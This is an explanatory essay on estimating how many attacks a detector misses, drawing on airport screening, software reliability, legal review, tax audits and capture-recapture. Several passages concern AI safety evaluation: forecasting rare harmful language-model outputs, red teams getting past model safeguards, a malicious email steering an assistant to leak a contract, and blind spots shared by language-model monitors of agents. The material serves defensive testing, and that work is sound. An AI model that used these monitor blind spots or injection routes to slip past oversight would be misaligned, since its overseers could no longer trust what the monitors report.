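A screener's score is meaningful only after many projections. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. In the first six months, a reliability of 70% took 93 projections per screener. In the last six months it took 189, because most screeners were scoring close to the maximum and differed less from one another. A reliability of 90%, which is more suitable for decisions about individuals, would have taken 728 projections, more than any screener saw in that period. Similarly, a company choosing between two filters that both catch nearly everything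 needs a large test to tell them apart.

### Covert tests at checkpoints

Projected images test only how well people read X-rays. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see threats only as projections may learn to assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it added no image. Covert tests reduce that risk and can also include hand searches.

In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In one test, the investigator set off an alarm, but the officer who searched him didn't find the fake explosive taped to his back. In a test of the scanner alone, that attempt would have counted as a detection.

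Catching 3 of 70 attempts gives a sensitivity of 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 12%. Bad luck can't explain such a low figure. But the government kept the details secret, so outsiders can't tell how difficult the attempts were or why the result was so much worse than the 79% at the European airport.

The 4% detection rate also can't be used to estimate how many guns passengers bring to checkpoints. US screeners found about 2,650 guns in carry-on bags in 2015. Dividing by 4.3% would suggest that passengers brought about 62,000, but many of the people caught say they forgot they had the gun with them. Screeners presumably find a forgotten gun more easily than one an investigator has tried to hide, so the calculation probably exaggerates the number of misses.

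### How rarity affects human searchers

A test can also raise people's scores by making threats more common. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect.

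Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that when targets are rare, people typically make fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct detections. They seem to need stronger evidence before reporting a target, like a filter with a raised threshold, and they stop searching sooner when they see nothing. Some misses are also hasty answers. In one set of experiments, people caught some of their own mistakes when they could correct their last response.

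How often each kind of target appears matters too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data that the psychologist Stephen Mitroff analysed from a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, a group that included 30 of the 78 kinds. An airport that mostly projects images of knives may therefore do little to keep screeners alert for bombs.

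Suppose the company has staff read suspicious emails, and a tester measures what share of attacks they catch in a batch where half the emails are attacks. If staff behave like the people in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, they will catch 93% of attacks in the test but only 70% in normal work, where 1% of the emails are attacks. If they catch 40 real attacks in a month, the test result implies that they missed 3, when they actually missed about 17.

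The tester can avoid much of this bias by mixing planted attacks into normal work all year, so that staff encounter planted and real attacks under the same conditions. The extra attacks may make staff better at catching real ones, but the measured sensitivity will apply only while the planting continues. Even a little planting can change how often staff see attacks. At 4,000 messages a day, 200 planted attacks a month would be less than 0.2% of the mail but would raise the monthly number of attacks from about 53 to 253.

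A filter with a fixed threshold doesn't have this problem, because it scores each message regardless of how many others were attacks. The people who review its alarms may still be affected.

### What a perfect score supports

Suppose the filter catches all 300 planted attacks in a test. Its miss rate might be zero, or it might miss one attack in 500 and have been lucky. If the true miss rate is m and the attacks are independent, the chance of catching all n is (1 − m)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for m gives

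m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 attacks, the limit is about 1%. If the filter's real miss rate were higher than that, it would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score.

This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it as a reminder to surgeons who reported no deaths or complications in a series of operations. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for more than 30 cases. With only 10, it gives a limit of 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%.

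A single miss in 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The limit can rise much further if the attacks aren't independent. If the tester made the 300 attacks by lightly rewording 10 originals, the filter may score every version of an original nearly the same. The test then provides little more evidence than 10 attacks would, and the limit is closer to 26% than to 1%.

### Why testing can't establish very low miss rates

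Lowering the upper limit on a filter's miss rate tenfold takes ten times as many tests. To show with 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than one attack in a million, the tester would need to run about 3 million independent attacks with no misses.

Engineers ran into this problem with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy, or about 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

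Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. In data that Butler and Finelli used, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft standard, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show what a failure-free test does support. If someone starts with no idea how reliable a system is and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

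t₀/(t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Similarly, a filter that has caught 300 attacks in a row has about an even chance of catching all of the next 300 and a 9% chance of catching all of the next 3,000.

A stronger claim needs other evidence, such as the record of similar products or a mathematical proof about the design. Littlewood and Strigini examined several such sources and concluded that even combined they fell well short of what the most demanding systems required.

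Testing and fixing a system brings diminishing returns. In one military-style command and control system, making the estimated average time to the next failure 3.6 times as long took nearly 12 times as much total testing. Faults that often cause errors tend to appear early, so the ones that remain are rarely triggered. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

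Repairing a detector also makes earlier results less useful, because the repair can introduce a new fault. If developers retrain the email filter on the 50 planted attacks it missed, testing it on the same 200 attacks will mostly show whether the training worked on those examples. The tester needs new attacks to estimate the retrained filter's sensitivity.

A detector is much quicker to test than an aircraft, though. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving only one input a month could be tested to their standard in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. At that speed, the email filter could examine 3 million planted attacks in less than four days. Judging the results would also be easy, since the right response to every planted attack is an alarm. Writing 3 million independent attacks that resemble real ones would be harder.

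In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible, but thought this made doubts about the test itself more important, such as whether the software that runs it and judges the answers can be trusted. A faulty test program that marks every attack as caught will give the filter a perfect score however many attacks are planted. The tester can check for this by switching the filter off for a few planted attacks and confirming that the program records them as misses.

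Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone can pay for.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from each test than whether the model passed or failed. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a harmful request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. They call the chance that a request produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sending the same request many times. Another method, which takes less computation, is to calculate how likely the model is to give one particular harmful answer.

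Most requests have tiny elicitation probabilities, so the danger comes largely from a few with high ones. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−a)

where C and a are constants that they estimate from the ten highest probabilities in a small test.

In an invented example, one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, one request in 10,000 will have a probability of at least about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 at least about 1.7%. A test that sent 1,000 requests once each would probably have found no harmful answers.

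A rare failure also becomes likely over enough requests. If a model receives 100,000 requests and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for information about dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

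The rule of three gives an upper limit and doesn't depend on a trend. Jones and colleagues' method gives a best guess for much larger numbers of requests, but it relies on the trend continuing. They tested it on sets up to about a thousand times larger than the original test, while a deployed model may receive billions of requests. They also drew the small and large sets from the same source, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may change their requests in response to the model. The method can therefore forecast only what happens with more attacks of the same kind.

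A similar approach might work for an email filter, though Jones and colleagues didn't test this. A filter that always gives the same text the same score has no elicitation probability, but its scores show how close each planted attack came to being missed. If the threshold is 0.5, catching every attack is less reassuring when 20 scored between 0.50 and 0.55 than when all scored above 0.9.

### Red teams and effort

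A red team looks for attacks that get past the detector, instead of measuring what share of a fixed set gets past it. One success proves that the detector has a weakness. But the team's success rate isn't an estimate of 1 − s, because the team drops methods that fail and develops those that show promise.

A failed search is harder to interpret. Jones and colleagues point out that automated searches can look in the wrong place or stop at a solution that isn't the best one. A team reporting a failed search therefore has to describe how hard it tried. Searches can also find failures too rare to ever occur in ordinary use, though an attacker who was also searching might still find them.

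In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that its experts had found a way around the safeguards of every system they had tested. But the time the experts needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes for one model to more than 7 hours for another released six months later. A team that gave up on the second model after 6 hours would have found no way through, even though one existed.

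Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough way to interpret a failed search. If a team has a constant but unknown chance of success each hour and fails for 40 hours, it has an even chance of succeeding in the next 40. The chance may be lower if the team has already tried its best ideas, or higher if it is still learning how the detector works. The estimate also applies only to that team, and an attacker with more skill or better tools might need much less time.

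The number of attempts alone is a poor measure of effort because some attempts are better than others. Jones and colleagues compared two AI models that wrote test requests, one of which cost 10 to 100 times as much to use as the other. With a fixed budget, the cheaper model could sometimes find a more effective request because it could make many more attempts. The researchers forecast which model would do better and were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that did better more often. When the models' results differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

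A useful report of a failed search would give the hours spent, the team's experience, the number of attempts, the computing budget and what the team could see of the detector. Readers could then compare these with what they expect from a real attacker.

### Attacks nobody thought to plant

The main objection to planted attacks is that they include only what the testers can imagine. If neither the filter's developers nor its testers have thought of some kind of attack, the filter may miss it every time and still get a perfect score. Planting more attacks of the same kinds doesn't help, because the rule of three gives an upper bound on the miss rate only for those kinds.

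This objection weakens good results much more than bad ones. The 50 planted attacks that the filter missed reveal real weaknesses, whatever other attacks exist. If planted attacks are also easier to detect than real ones, as at the European airport, the filter's 75% detection rate is probably too high and the estimate of 13 missed attacks too low. Even 13 missed attacks are enough to justify improving the filter.

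One way to widen the range of attacks is to use varied testers. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, people succeeded in scenarios where the automated attack had failed. The company should report each group's results separately. If the filter catches 90% of attacks from one team, 85% from a second and 40% from a third, the average of 72% hides the most useful finding, which is that the filter misses most of the third team's attacks. Similar results across teams are less informative if the teams trained together or took their ideas from the same publications.

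Unannounced tests prevent staff from being unusually careful on the day and developers from adjusting the filter beforehand, so the result is closer to normal performance. But they don't make the planted attacks more varied if the tester has a narrow set of ideas.

Testers can copy attacks from real incidents rather than rely on their imagination. The company could take emails from a real phishing campaign, replace the harmful instructions with harmless ones and send them through the filter. Attackers have used these methods, though they may since have switched to others.

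The tester also has to check how the company learned of each incident. If the company replays the 40 real attacks that its filter caught last month, the filter will catch them all again and appear to have a sensitivity of 100%. Incidents that customers reported or that investigators found in other records make a better test, because their discovery didn't depend on the filter.

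## Sampling passed cases and comparing detectors

To look for attacks that nobody thought to plant, the company can draw a random sample of the cases the filter passed and judge each one by other means, such as asking the supposed sender or checking which files left the company afterwards.

Suppose the monitor that watched an AI agent and led staff to 100 confirmed attacks passed 1,000,000 sessions, rounding up. Investigators pick 3,000 of these at random, examine them closely and find no attacks. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that attacks make up no more than about 0.1% of the passed sessions. But 0.1% of 1,000,000 is 1,000 missed attacks, so the monitor may have caught only 100 of 1,100 attacks, a sensitivity of 9%.

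| Sessions sampled, with no attacks found | Misses still possible | Lowest possible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 30,000 | 98 | 50% |
| 240,000 | 11 | 90% |

The sample in the last row is nearly a quarter of all the sessions. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 40,000 hours.

A sample that contains attacks can be smaller and still more conclusive than one that contains none. In an earlier example, investigators found 9 attacks in 10,000 silent sessions, which suggested about 900 misses. Allowing for chance, the true number could be from about 400 to 1,700, so the monitor's sensitivity is between 6% and 20%. The sample is easily large enough to show that the monitor doesn't catch 90% of attacks, though showing that it does would take a sample more than twenty times as large.

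### Sampling more heavily at higher scores

Investigators can find more missed attacks by concentrating on sessions that the monitor scored as slightly suspicious. Suppose its threshold is 0.5. Of the 1,000,000 passed sessions, 10,000 scored between 0.1 and 0.5, and the other 990,000 scored below 0.1. Investigators check 2,000 sessions from the first group and 1,000 from the second.

They then have to weight what they find. Each sampled session stands for 5 sessions (10,000/2,000) in the higher-scoring group and 990 in the lower-scoring group. If they find 20 attacks in the first group and none in the second, they estimate 100 misses. Without the weights, they would estimate more than 6,600 misses from the same 20 attacks in 3,000 sampled sessions.

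A uniform sample of 3,000 would have included only about 30 sessions from the higher-scoring group and would probably have found none of these borderline attacks. But the investigators now know less about the other 99% of sessions, from which they sampled only 1,000. Finding no attacks in that sample is compatible with nearly 3,000 misses among the 990,000 low-scoring sessions, three times as many as the uniform sample allowed across all sessions.

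Blind spots lie mostly in that low-scoring group, because a monitor gives an attack in a blind spot about the same score as harmless activity, whereas a borderline attack scores just below the threshold. If the investigators found one attack among the 1,000 low scorers, their estimate would rise by 990. A single attack would be a very imprecise basis for an estimate, but it would also be the most useful thing they had found, because it could show them a kind of attack that the monitor doesn't recognise.

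The investigators could instead concentrate on sessions that look risky because of something the monitor doesn't check, such as a large file transfer. That way, they don't rely on the monitor to decide where to look for its own mistakes.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers already sample passed cases, and courts have argued about how they should do it. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Software ranks the documents by likely relevance, and people read from the top and stop at some point. In an elusion test, reviewers then read a random sample of what the software discarded. Relativity's *Review validation statistics*, the documentation for a widely used review program, describes the elusion rate as the "error rate of the discard pile".

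Some lawyers set a stricter standard for the most important documents and accept a search only if the sample contains none of them. e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) describes such a test and notes that finding none in the sample doesn't prove there are none in the rest of the pile.

A low elusion rate doesn't mean that the search missed few documents. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article on a website for specialists in electronic evidence, gives an invented example with 5 million documents:

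| Pile | Documents | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and marked relevant | 250,000 | 450 of 500 | 225,000 |
| Read and marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 200 of 500 | 300,000 |
| Never read | 4,000,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 80,000 |

An ordinary elusion test uses only the bottom row. The elusion rate is 40/2,000, or 2%, which implies 80,000 relevant documents among the unread ones. The search appears to have found 250,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, or 76%, so its miss rate is 24% even though the elusion rate is only 2%. Similarly, a detector can miss a large share of attacks even if there is only a small chance of an attack each time it stays silent.

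Even 76% is far too high, because it assumes people correctly judged every document they read, and the other two samples show they didn't. The search found 225,000 of 605,000 relevant documents, or 37%.

A real review produced a similar gap. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two ways to search 45,004 documents from an archive of opioid litigation. One search used software and human reviewers. According to ACEDS, its elusion test found nothing relevant in the discard pile, so the software reported that it had found 100% of the relevant documents. An expert then judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the search had sorted it, and the figure fell to 64%. The human reviewers had read the missing documents and wrongly marked them irrelevant. The other search, which used a generative AI tool, found 88%, according to Neil Cameron's *Gen AI TAR*.

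An adviser to plaintiffs wrote the ACEDS article, and plaintiffs benefit when courts demand stricter tests. But judges in at least two recent US cases, about Uber and about insulin prices, took the same view and refused to accept an elusion sample alone.

A security team can make this mistake with alarms. Staff dismissed 2,000 of the monitor's 2,100 alarms as false. If 5% of those dismissals were wrong, staff overlooked another 100 attacks. Sampling silent sessions would not reveal them, so the team needs to sample the dismissed alarms too.

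### Random tax audits and the limits of reviewers

Most audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) target tax returns that look suspicious. Those audits can't show how many ordinary-looking returns are wrong, so the IRS also audits returns at random. An older programme examined about 50,000 individual returns roughly every three years, according to B. Erard & Associates' *Compliance Measurement and Workload Selection with Operational Audit Data*. Its successor, the National Research Program, started with about 46,000 returns. Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure* reported that this first study deliberately included extra high-income returns and estimated the gap between taxes owed and taxes paid on time at more than $300 billion a year.

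Random audits can also improve the detector. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Closing the gap* (2007) argues that their real value is in showing the IRS which returns to choose for ordinary audits.

But the examiners who check the random returns also miss some underreporting. The IRS corrects for this statistically, which raises its estimate of tax lost to individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Nearly half of the corrected estimate is therefore tax that no examiner found.

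The correction relies on differences between examiners. If some find much more than others on similar returns, the others have presumably missed something. The comparison doesn't measure evasion that even the best examiners miss. GAO also found that the IRS hadn't analysed why its examiners appeared to miss so much. In July 2025 the IRS told GAO that it was developing a new method and planned to use it in an estimate due in summer 2026.

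Some evasion seems to escape random audits almost entirely. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, a 2021 working paper whose authors included two IRS researchers, examined evasion through offshore intermediaries and through businesses whose profits are taxable on their owners' returns. According to Deloitte's *IRS random audits underestimate noncompliance among high-income taxpayers, new report says* (2021), the paper found that random audits are good at detecting common evasion, such as unreported self-employment income, but miss a substantial portion of evasion at the top of the income scale. Sampling more high-income returns doesn't solve this, because an examiner who sees no sign of an offshore account will pass the return however the IRS selected it.

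Reviewers can also mistake harmless sessions for attacks. Suppose a sample of 10,000 silent sessions contains 9 attacks, and reviewers recognise 70% of attacks but wrongly label 0.1% of harmless sessions as attacks. They will report about 16 attacks, of which only 6 are real. Unless someone checks each reported attack again, false alarms will make up most of the estimate of missed attacks.

After that check, about 6 attacks remain. If the company knows that its reviewers recognise 70% of attacks, it can divide by 0.7 to get back to 9. It can measure the 70% by secretly mixing known attacks into the sample, which also stops reviewers from assuming that every case is harmless because the monitor passed it. The correction can't account for a kind of attack that the reviewers don't recognise and nobody thought to mix in.

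The risk is greater when an AI system reviews the sample, because it may make the same mistakes as the detector. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used language models to grade other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A language model that reviews cases that another model did not flag could overrate that detector in the same way.

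### Estimating missed attacks from the overlap between two detectors

A second detector can give evidence about the first without anyone reviewing a sample of the cases the first one passed. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and later check what share of a new catch is marked.

Suppose two detectors examine the same sessions and staff check every alarm. The first detector caught n₁ real attacks, the second caught n₂, and m of these were the same attacks. If the detectors err independently, the first should have caught the same share of the second's attacks as of all attacks. If N is the total number of attacks, then

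m/n₂ = n₁/N, which gives N = n₁n₂/m

If the first detector catches 60 attacks, the second catches 50, and 30 attacks are in both sets, the estimated total is 60 × 50/30, or 100 attacks. The first detector's estimated sensitivity is therefore 60% and the second's is 50%.

| | Second detector caught | Second detector missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector caught | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| First detector missed | 20 | 20 (estimated) | 40 |
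| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Staff can count three of the four inner cells. The two detectors together caught 60 + 50 − 30, or 80 attacks, so the estimate implies that 20 got past both. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* covers the same kind of data in medicine, where doctors apply two tests but confirm the disease only in people who test positive.

If there were another 100 attacks that neither detector could catch, like fish in the lake that never enter either net, the first detector would still catch 60 and the second 50, with 30 in common. The estimate would therefore remain 100, but there would be 200 attacks, and the two detectors together would have missed 120 of them.

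Attacks that are hard to detect, but not invisible, can also distort the estimate. Suppose there are 100 attacks, and one detector catches 60 while the other catches 50. Both are good at catching the same easy attacks, so 45 are caught by both. The estimated total falls to about 67. Together the detectors caught 65, so the company would conclude that they had missed only about 2 attacks when they had really missed 35. The more the detectors agree, the fewer missed attacks the company will estimate, even when they agree because they share a weakness, as they do here.

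A third detector can reveal some of this dependence, because staff can compare the first two on the attacks that the third caught, but it provides no information about attacks that all three miss. Even a large group of models can fail on the same cases. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 language models in its test got wrong. Those questions had ten possible answers, so the models sometimes chose different wrong ones, and their disagreement showed that some of them were wrong. When detectors all miss an attack, they all stay silent, so there is no disagreement to reveal the error.

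### Estimating error rates without ground truth

Capture-recapture requires staff to check every alarm. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) showed that people can estimate the error rates of two tests without knowing which positives are correct, if they apply both tests to two populations with different prevalences.

The six unknowns are each test's false alarm rate and miss rate, and the prevalence in each population. People in each population fall into four groups, depending on whether they test positive on both tests, only the first, only the second or neither. The four groups' shares add up to 100%, so each population provides three independent numbers. Two populations provide six, enough to solve for the unknowns.

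Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data from a school district and a sanatorium:

| Population | Both positive | Mantoux test only | Tine test only | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| Sanatorium | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

When the Mantoux and Tine tests disagreed, the cause was usually a false alarm in the school district, where few people had tuberculosis, and a missed case in the sanatorium, where most people did. The estimated prevalence was 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. The Mantoux test missed an estimated 3.4% of cases, and the Tine test 3.1%.

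In this example, laboratory cultures had confirmed tuberculosis in 362 patients, which allowed a partial check of the estimates. The tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of these patients, close to the estimated rates.

The method depends on four assumptions, and attacks on a company's email could break any of them:

| Assumption | How it could fail for two email filters |
|---|---|
| Prevalence differs between the populations | Attacks are equally common in both streams of mail |
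| Each test has the same error rates in both populations | Outsiders and compromised staff accounts use different kinds of attack |
| The tests err independently, once the true condition is fixed | Both filters miss the same subtle attacks |
| Each test does better than guessing | A filter flags harmless mail more often than attacks |

The last assumption is necessary because the equations have two solutions, one with the sick and healthy groups swapped. If prevalence is the same in both populations, the equations can have infinitely many solutions.

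Hui and Walter thought independence was reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Two skin tests are less obviously unrelated. The cultures support their estimates here, but most users of the method have no such check. With six numbers and six unknowns, there is usually no data left over to test the assumptions. A third population would help, because it adds three numbers and only one new unknown.

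This method also fails for attacks that neither filter can detect. If both filters treat some attacks exactly like harmless mail, the calculation counts those attacks as harmless. The equations fit perfectly, but both filters appear more sensitive than they are.

### How often separate detectors fail together

Both methods assume independent errors, as does multiplying two detectors' miss rates to estimate how much both will miss. Software engineers once hoped to get this independence by having separate people write the same program. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

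Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether an object is a threat. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong, even if its final decision was right.

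Six versions never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the versions had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved versions from both universities, so sharing a classroom didn't explain them. Several programmers made the same mistakes in geometry, such as checking whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgetting that the angle can also be 180 degrees. About half of all the faults affected more than one version.

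The experiment used small programs for a single problem, and Knight and Leveson didn't claim that separate versions are useless. Supporters of the approach criticised the paper, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence in the most reliable systems. Interest in the approach has revived recently because language models have made extra versions easy to write, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

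Language models also make the same mistakes as each other. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. More accurate models may therefore be less independent as checks on each other. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong agreed on the wrong answer 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model.

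These figures describe *which* wrong answer the models chose. For detectors, it matters more how often they are wrong on the same case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independence would have predicted fewer than one. Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of judges,

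k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, which is much less than the near certainty that nine independent votes would give.

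People often disagree about such sentences, and Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the models' errors may be defensible. But *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found a similar overlap in a task closer to security. Five models each decided whether a software package was relevant to cryptography, and together they were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations.

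### Mixing rules with language models

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) directly compared two kinds of detector that decide whether to allow actions proposed by AI agents, such as deleting a database. One detector was a set of 174 written rules that looked for patterns in the text, and the others were language models. The test included 560 actions that a detector should have blocked.

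The rules missed 13.4% of these actions, and one of the models missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, there would be about 8 actions that both missed, and there were 7. Two models that each missed 10.5% would both have missed about 6 actions if their errors were independent, but they both missed 29.

Yang knew how many actions needed blocking, so these results can show how capture-recapture would have performed. The counts below are calculated from the rounded percentages.

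| Pair | First caught | Second caught | Both caught | Estimated missed by both | Really missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a language model | 485 | 501 | 433 | 8 | 7 |
| Two language models | 501 | 501 | 471 | 2 | 29 |

The estimate is almost exactly right for the mixed pair but far too low for the two models. An operator who saw only the alarms could not have told which estimate to trust, and the wrong one would have looked better to them.

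How much a second silence lowers the chance of an attack also depends on which detector it comes from. If 5% of actions are attacks and false alarms are negligible, silence from one model lowers the chance that an action is an attack to about 0.55%. If the second model is also silent, the chance falls only to 0.27%, but if the rules are silent instead, it falls to 0.07%.

Yang's test gave the rules some advantages. The developers had added rules after seeing failures on some of the same actions, and on a held-out collection the rules missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked. Nobody in the test was trying to evade the rules, but an attacker who knew them could write actions that none of them matched. On a third-party collection, where every detector missed most cases, the mixed pairs were only about midway between independence and complete overlap.

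It is also unclear why the models fail on the same cases. Some cases may be harder for any detector that reads the same text. Difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the overlap between the models' misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and defined a miss. If difficulty is the main cause, replacing one model with another company's won't help much, and the second detector will need information that the first one lacks.

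### Choosing a second detector

Two detectors can differ in the data they read, the method they use and the point from which they monitor. The table lists some detectors that could be paired with the company's email filter.

| Second detector | What it still shares with the filter |
|---|---|
| The same filter, run again | Everything |
| Another company's model, reading the same emails | The text, and probably many of the same errors |
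| Written rules, applied to the same emails | The text, and any gap in which emails arrive for checking |
| A log of files leaving the company, kept on another machine | Staff's idea of what is worth recording |

The first three rows depend on the email revealing something. The log in the last row could show a confidential file going to an unfamiliar address however the attacker worded the email, and it survives an attack on the filter's computer. But it would miss an attack that only changed the wording of a summary, so the company can't assume from a clean log that everything the filter did was safe.

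To choose between candidate detectors, the company can plant attacks and count how many get past both the filter and each candidate. A candidate's own miss rate is a poor guide. In Yang's study, extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth but caught none of the attacks that groups of three language models had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of attacks but caught a few that those groups had missed.

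The best second detector for catching attacks isn't necessarily the best for estimating how many remain. Suppose there are 100 attacks. The filter catches 60, and the second detector catches the other 40 plus 2 of the filter's, so together they catch all 100. But the capture-recapture estimate is 60 × 42/2, or 1,260 attacks, because under this method such a small overlap implies that both detectors miss nearly all attacks. Reviewing a random sample of the sessions that both detectors passed could correct the estimate, as long as the reviewers could recognise an attack.

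## Attacks discovered by outsiders

People outside the company can discover attacks that its filter missed. Suppose a malicious email gets past the filter and makes the assistant send a client's contract to a stranger. The filter's log shows no alert, but the client may hear from a blackmailer, or police may find the contract on a criminal's computer months later. The client and the police notice the effects of the email without seeing it, so the wording that fooled the filter makes no difference to them. An attacker who controls the filter's computer also can't delete their records.

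Victims, business partners and investigators act as extra detectors that use almost none of the information the filter relies on. They also miss many attacks. Some attacks have no visible effects, and someone who finds stolen files may not know where they came from or may decide to keep quiet.

### How often outsiders notice first

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers intrusions that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated during 2025. The victim organisation noticed the intrusion first in 52% of cases, an outside body told it in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in the other 14%. In 2024, victims and outside bodies were each first in 43% of cases.

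Attackers announce themselves mostly when they want money. In cases involving ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, the victim first learned of the attack from the attackers 44% of the time. Spies have good reason to stay hidden, and the median time from break-in to discovery was 122 days for espionage, compared with 14 days across all of Mandiant's cases.

The 52% figure leaves out intrusions that nobody has found, so it is not a sensitivity. If 1,000 intrusions come to light and the victims notice 520 of them first, but another 1,000 stay hidden, the victims have noticed only 26% of all intrusions. Selection could also make the figure too low, because Mandiant sees only the cases it investigates, and an organisation that quickly catches a small intrusion may never call in an outside firm. When an outsider noticed first, the figure also doesn't show whether an internal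 detector had already raised an alarm that staff overlooked.

Leaving out hidden intrusions also makes the median time to discovery look too short. Suppose 100 discovered intrusions lasted a median of 14 days, and another 50, still undiscovered, have already lasted longer than any of them. The median for all 150 is then about the length of the 75th shortest discovered intrusion. If more than 100 were undiscovered, most of the intrusions would still be going on, and nobody could calculate the median.

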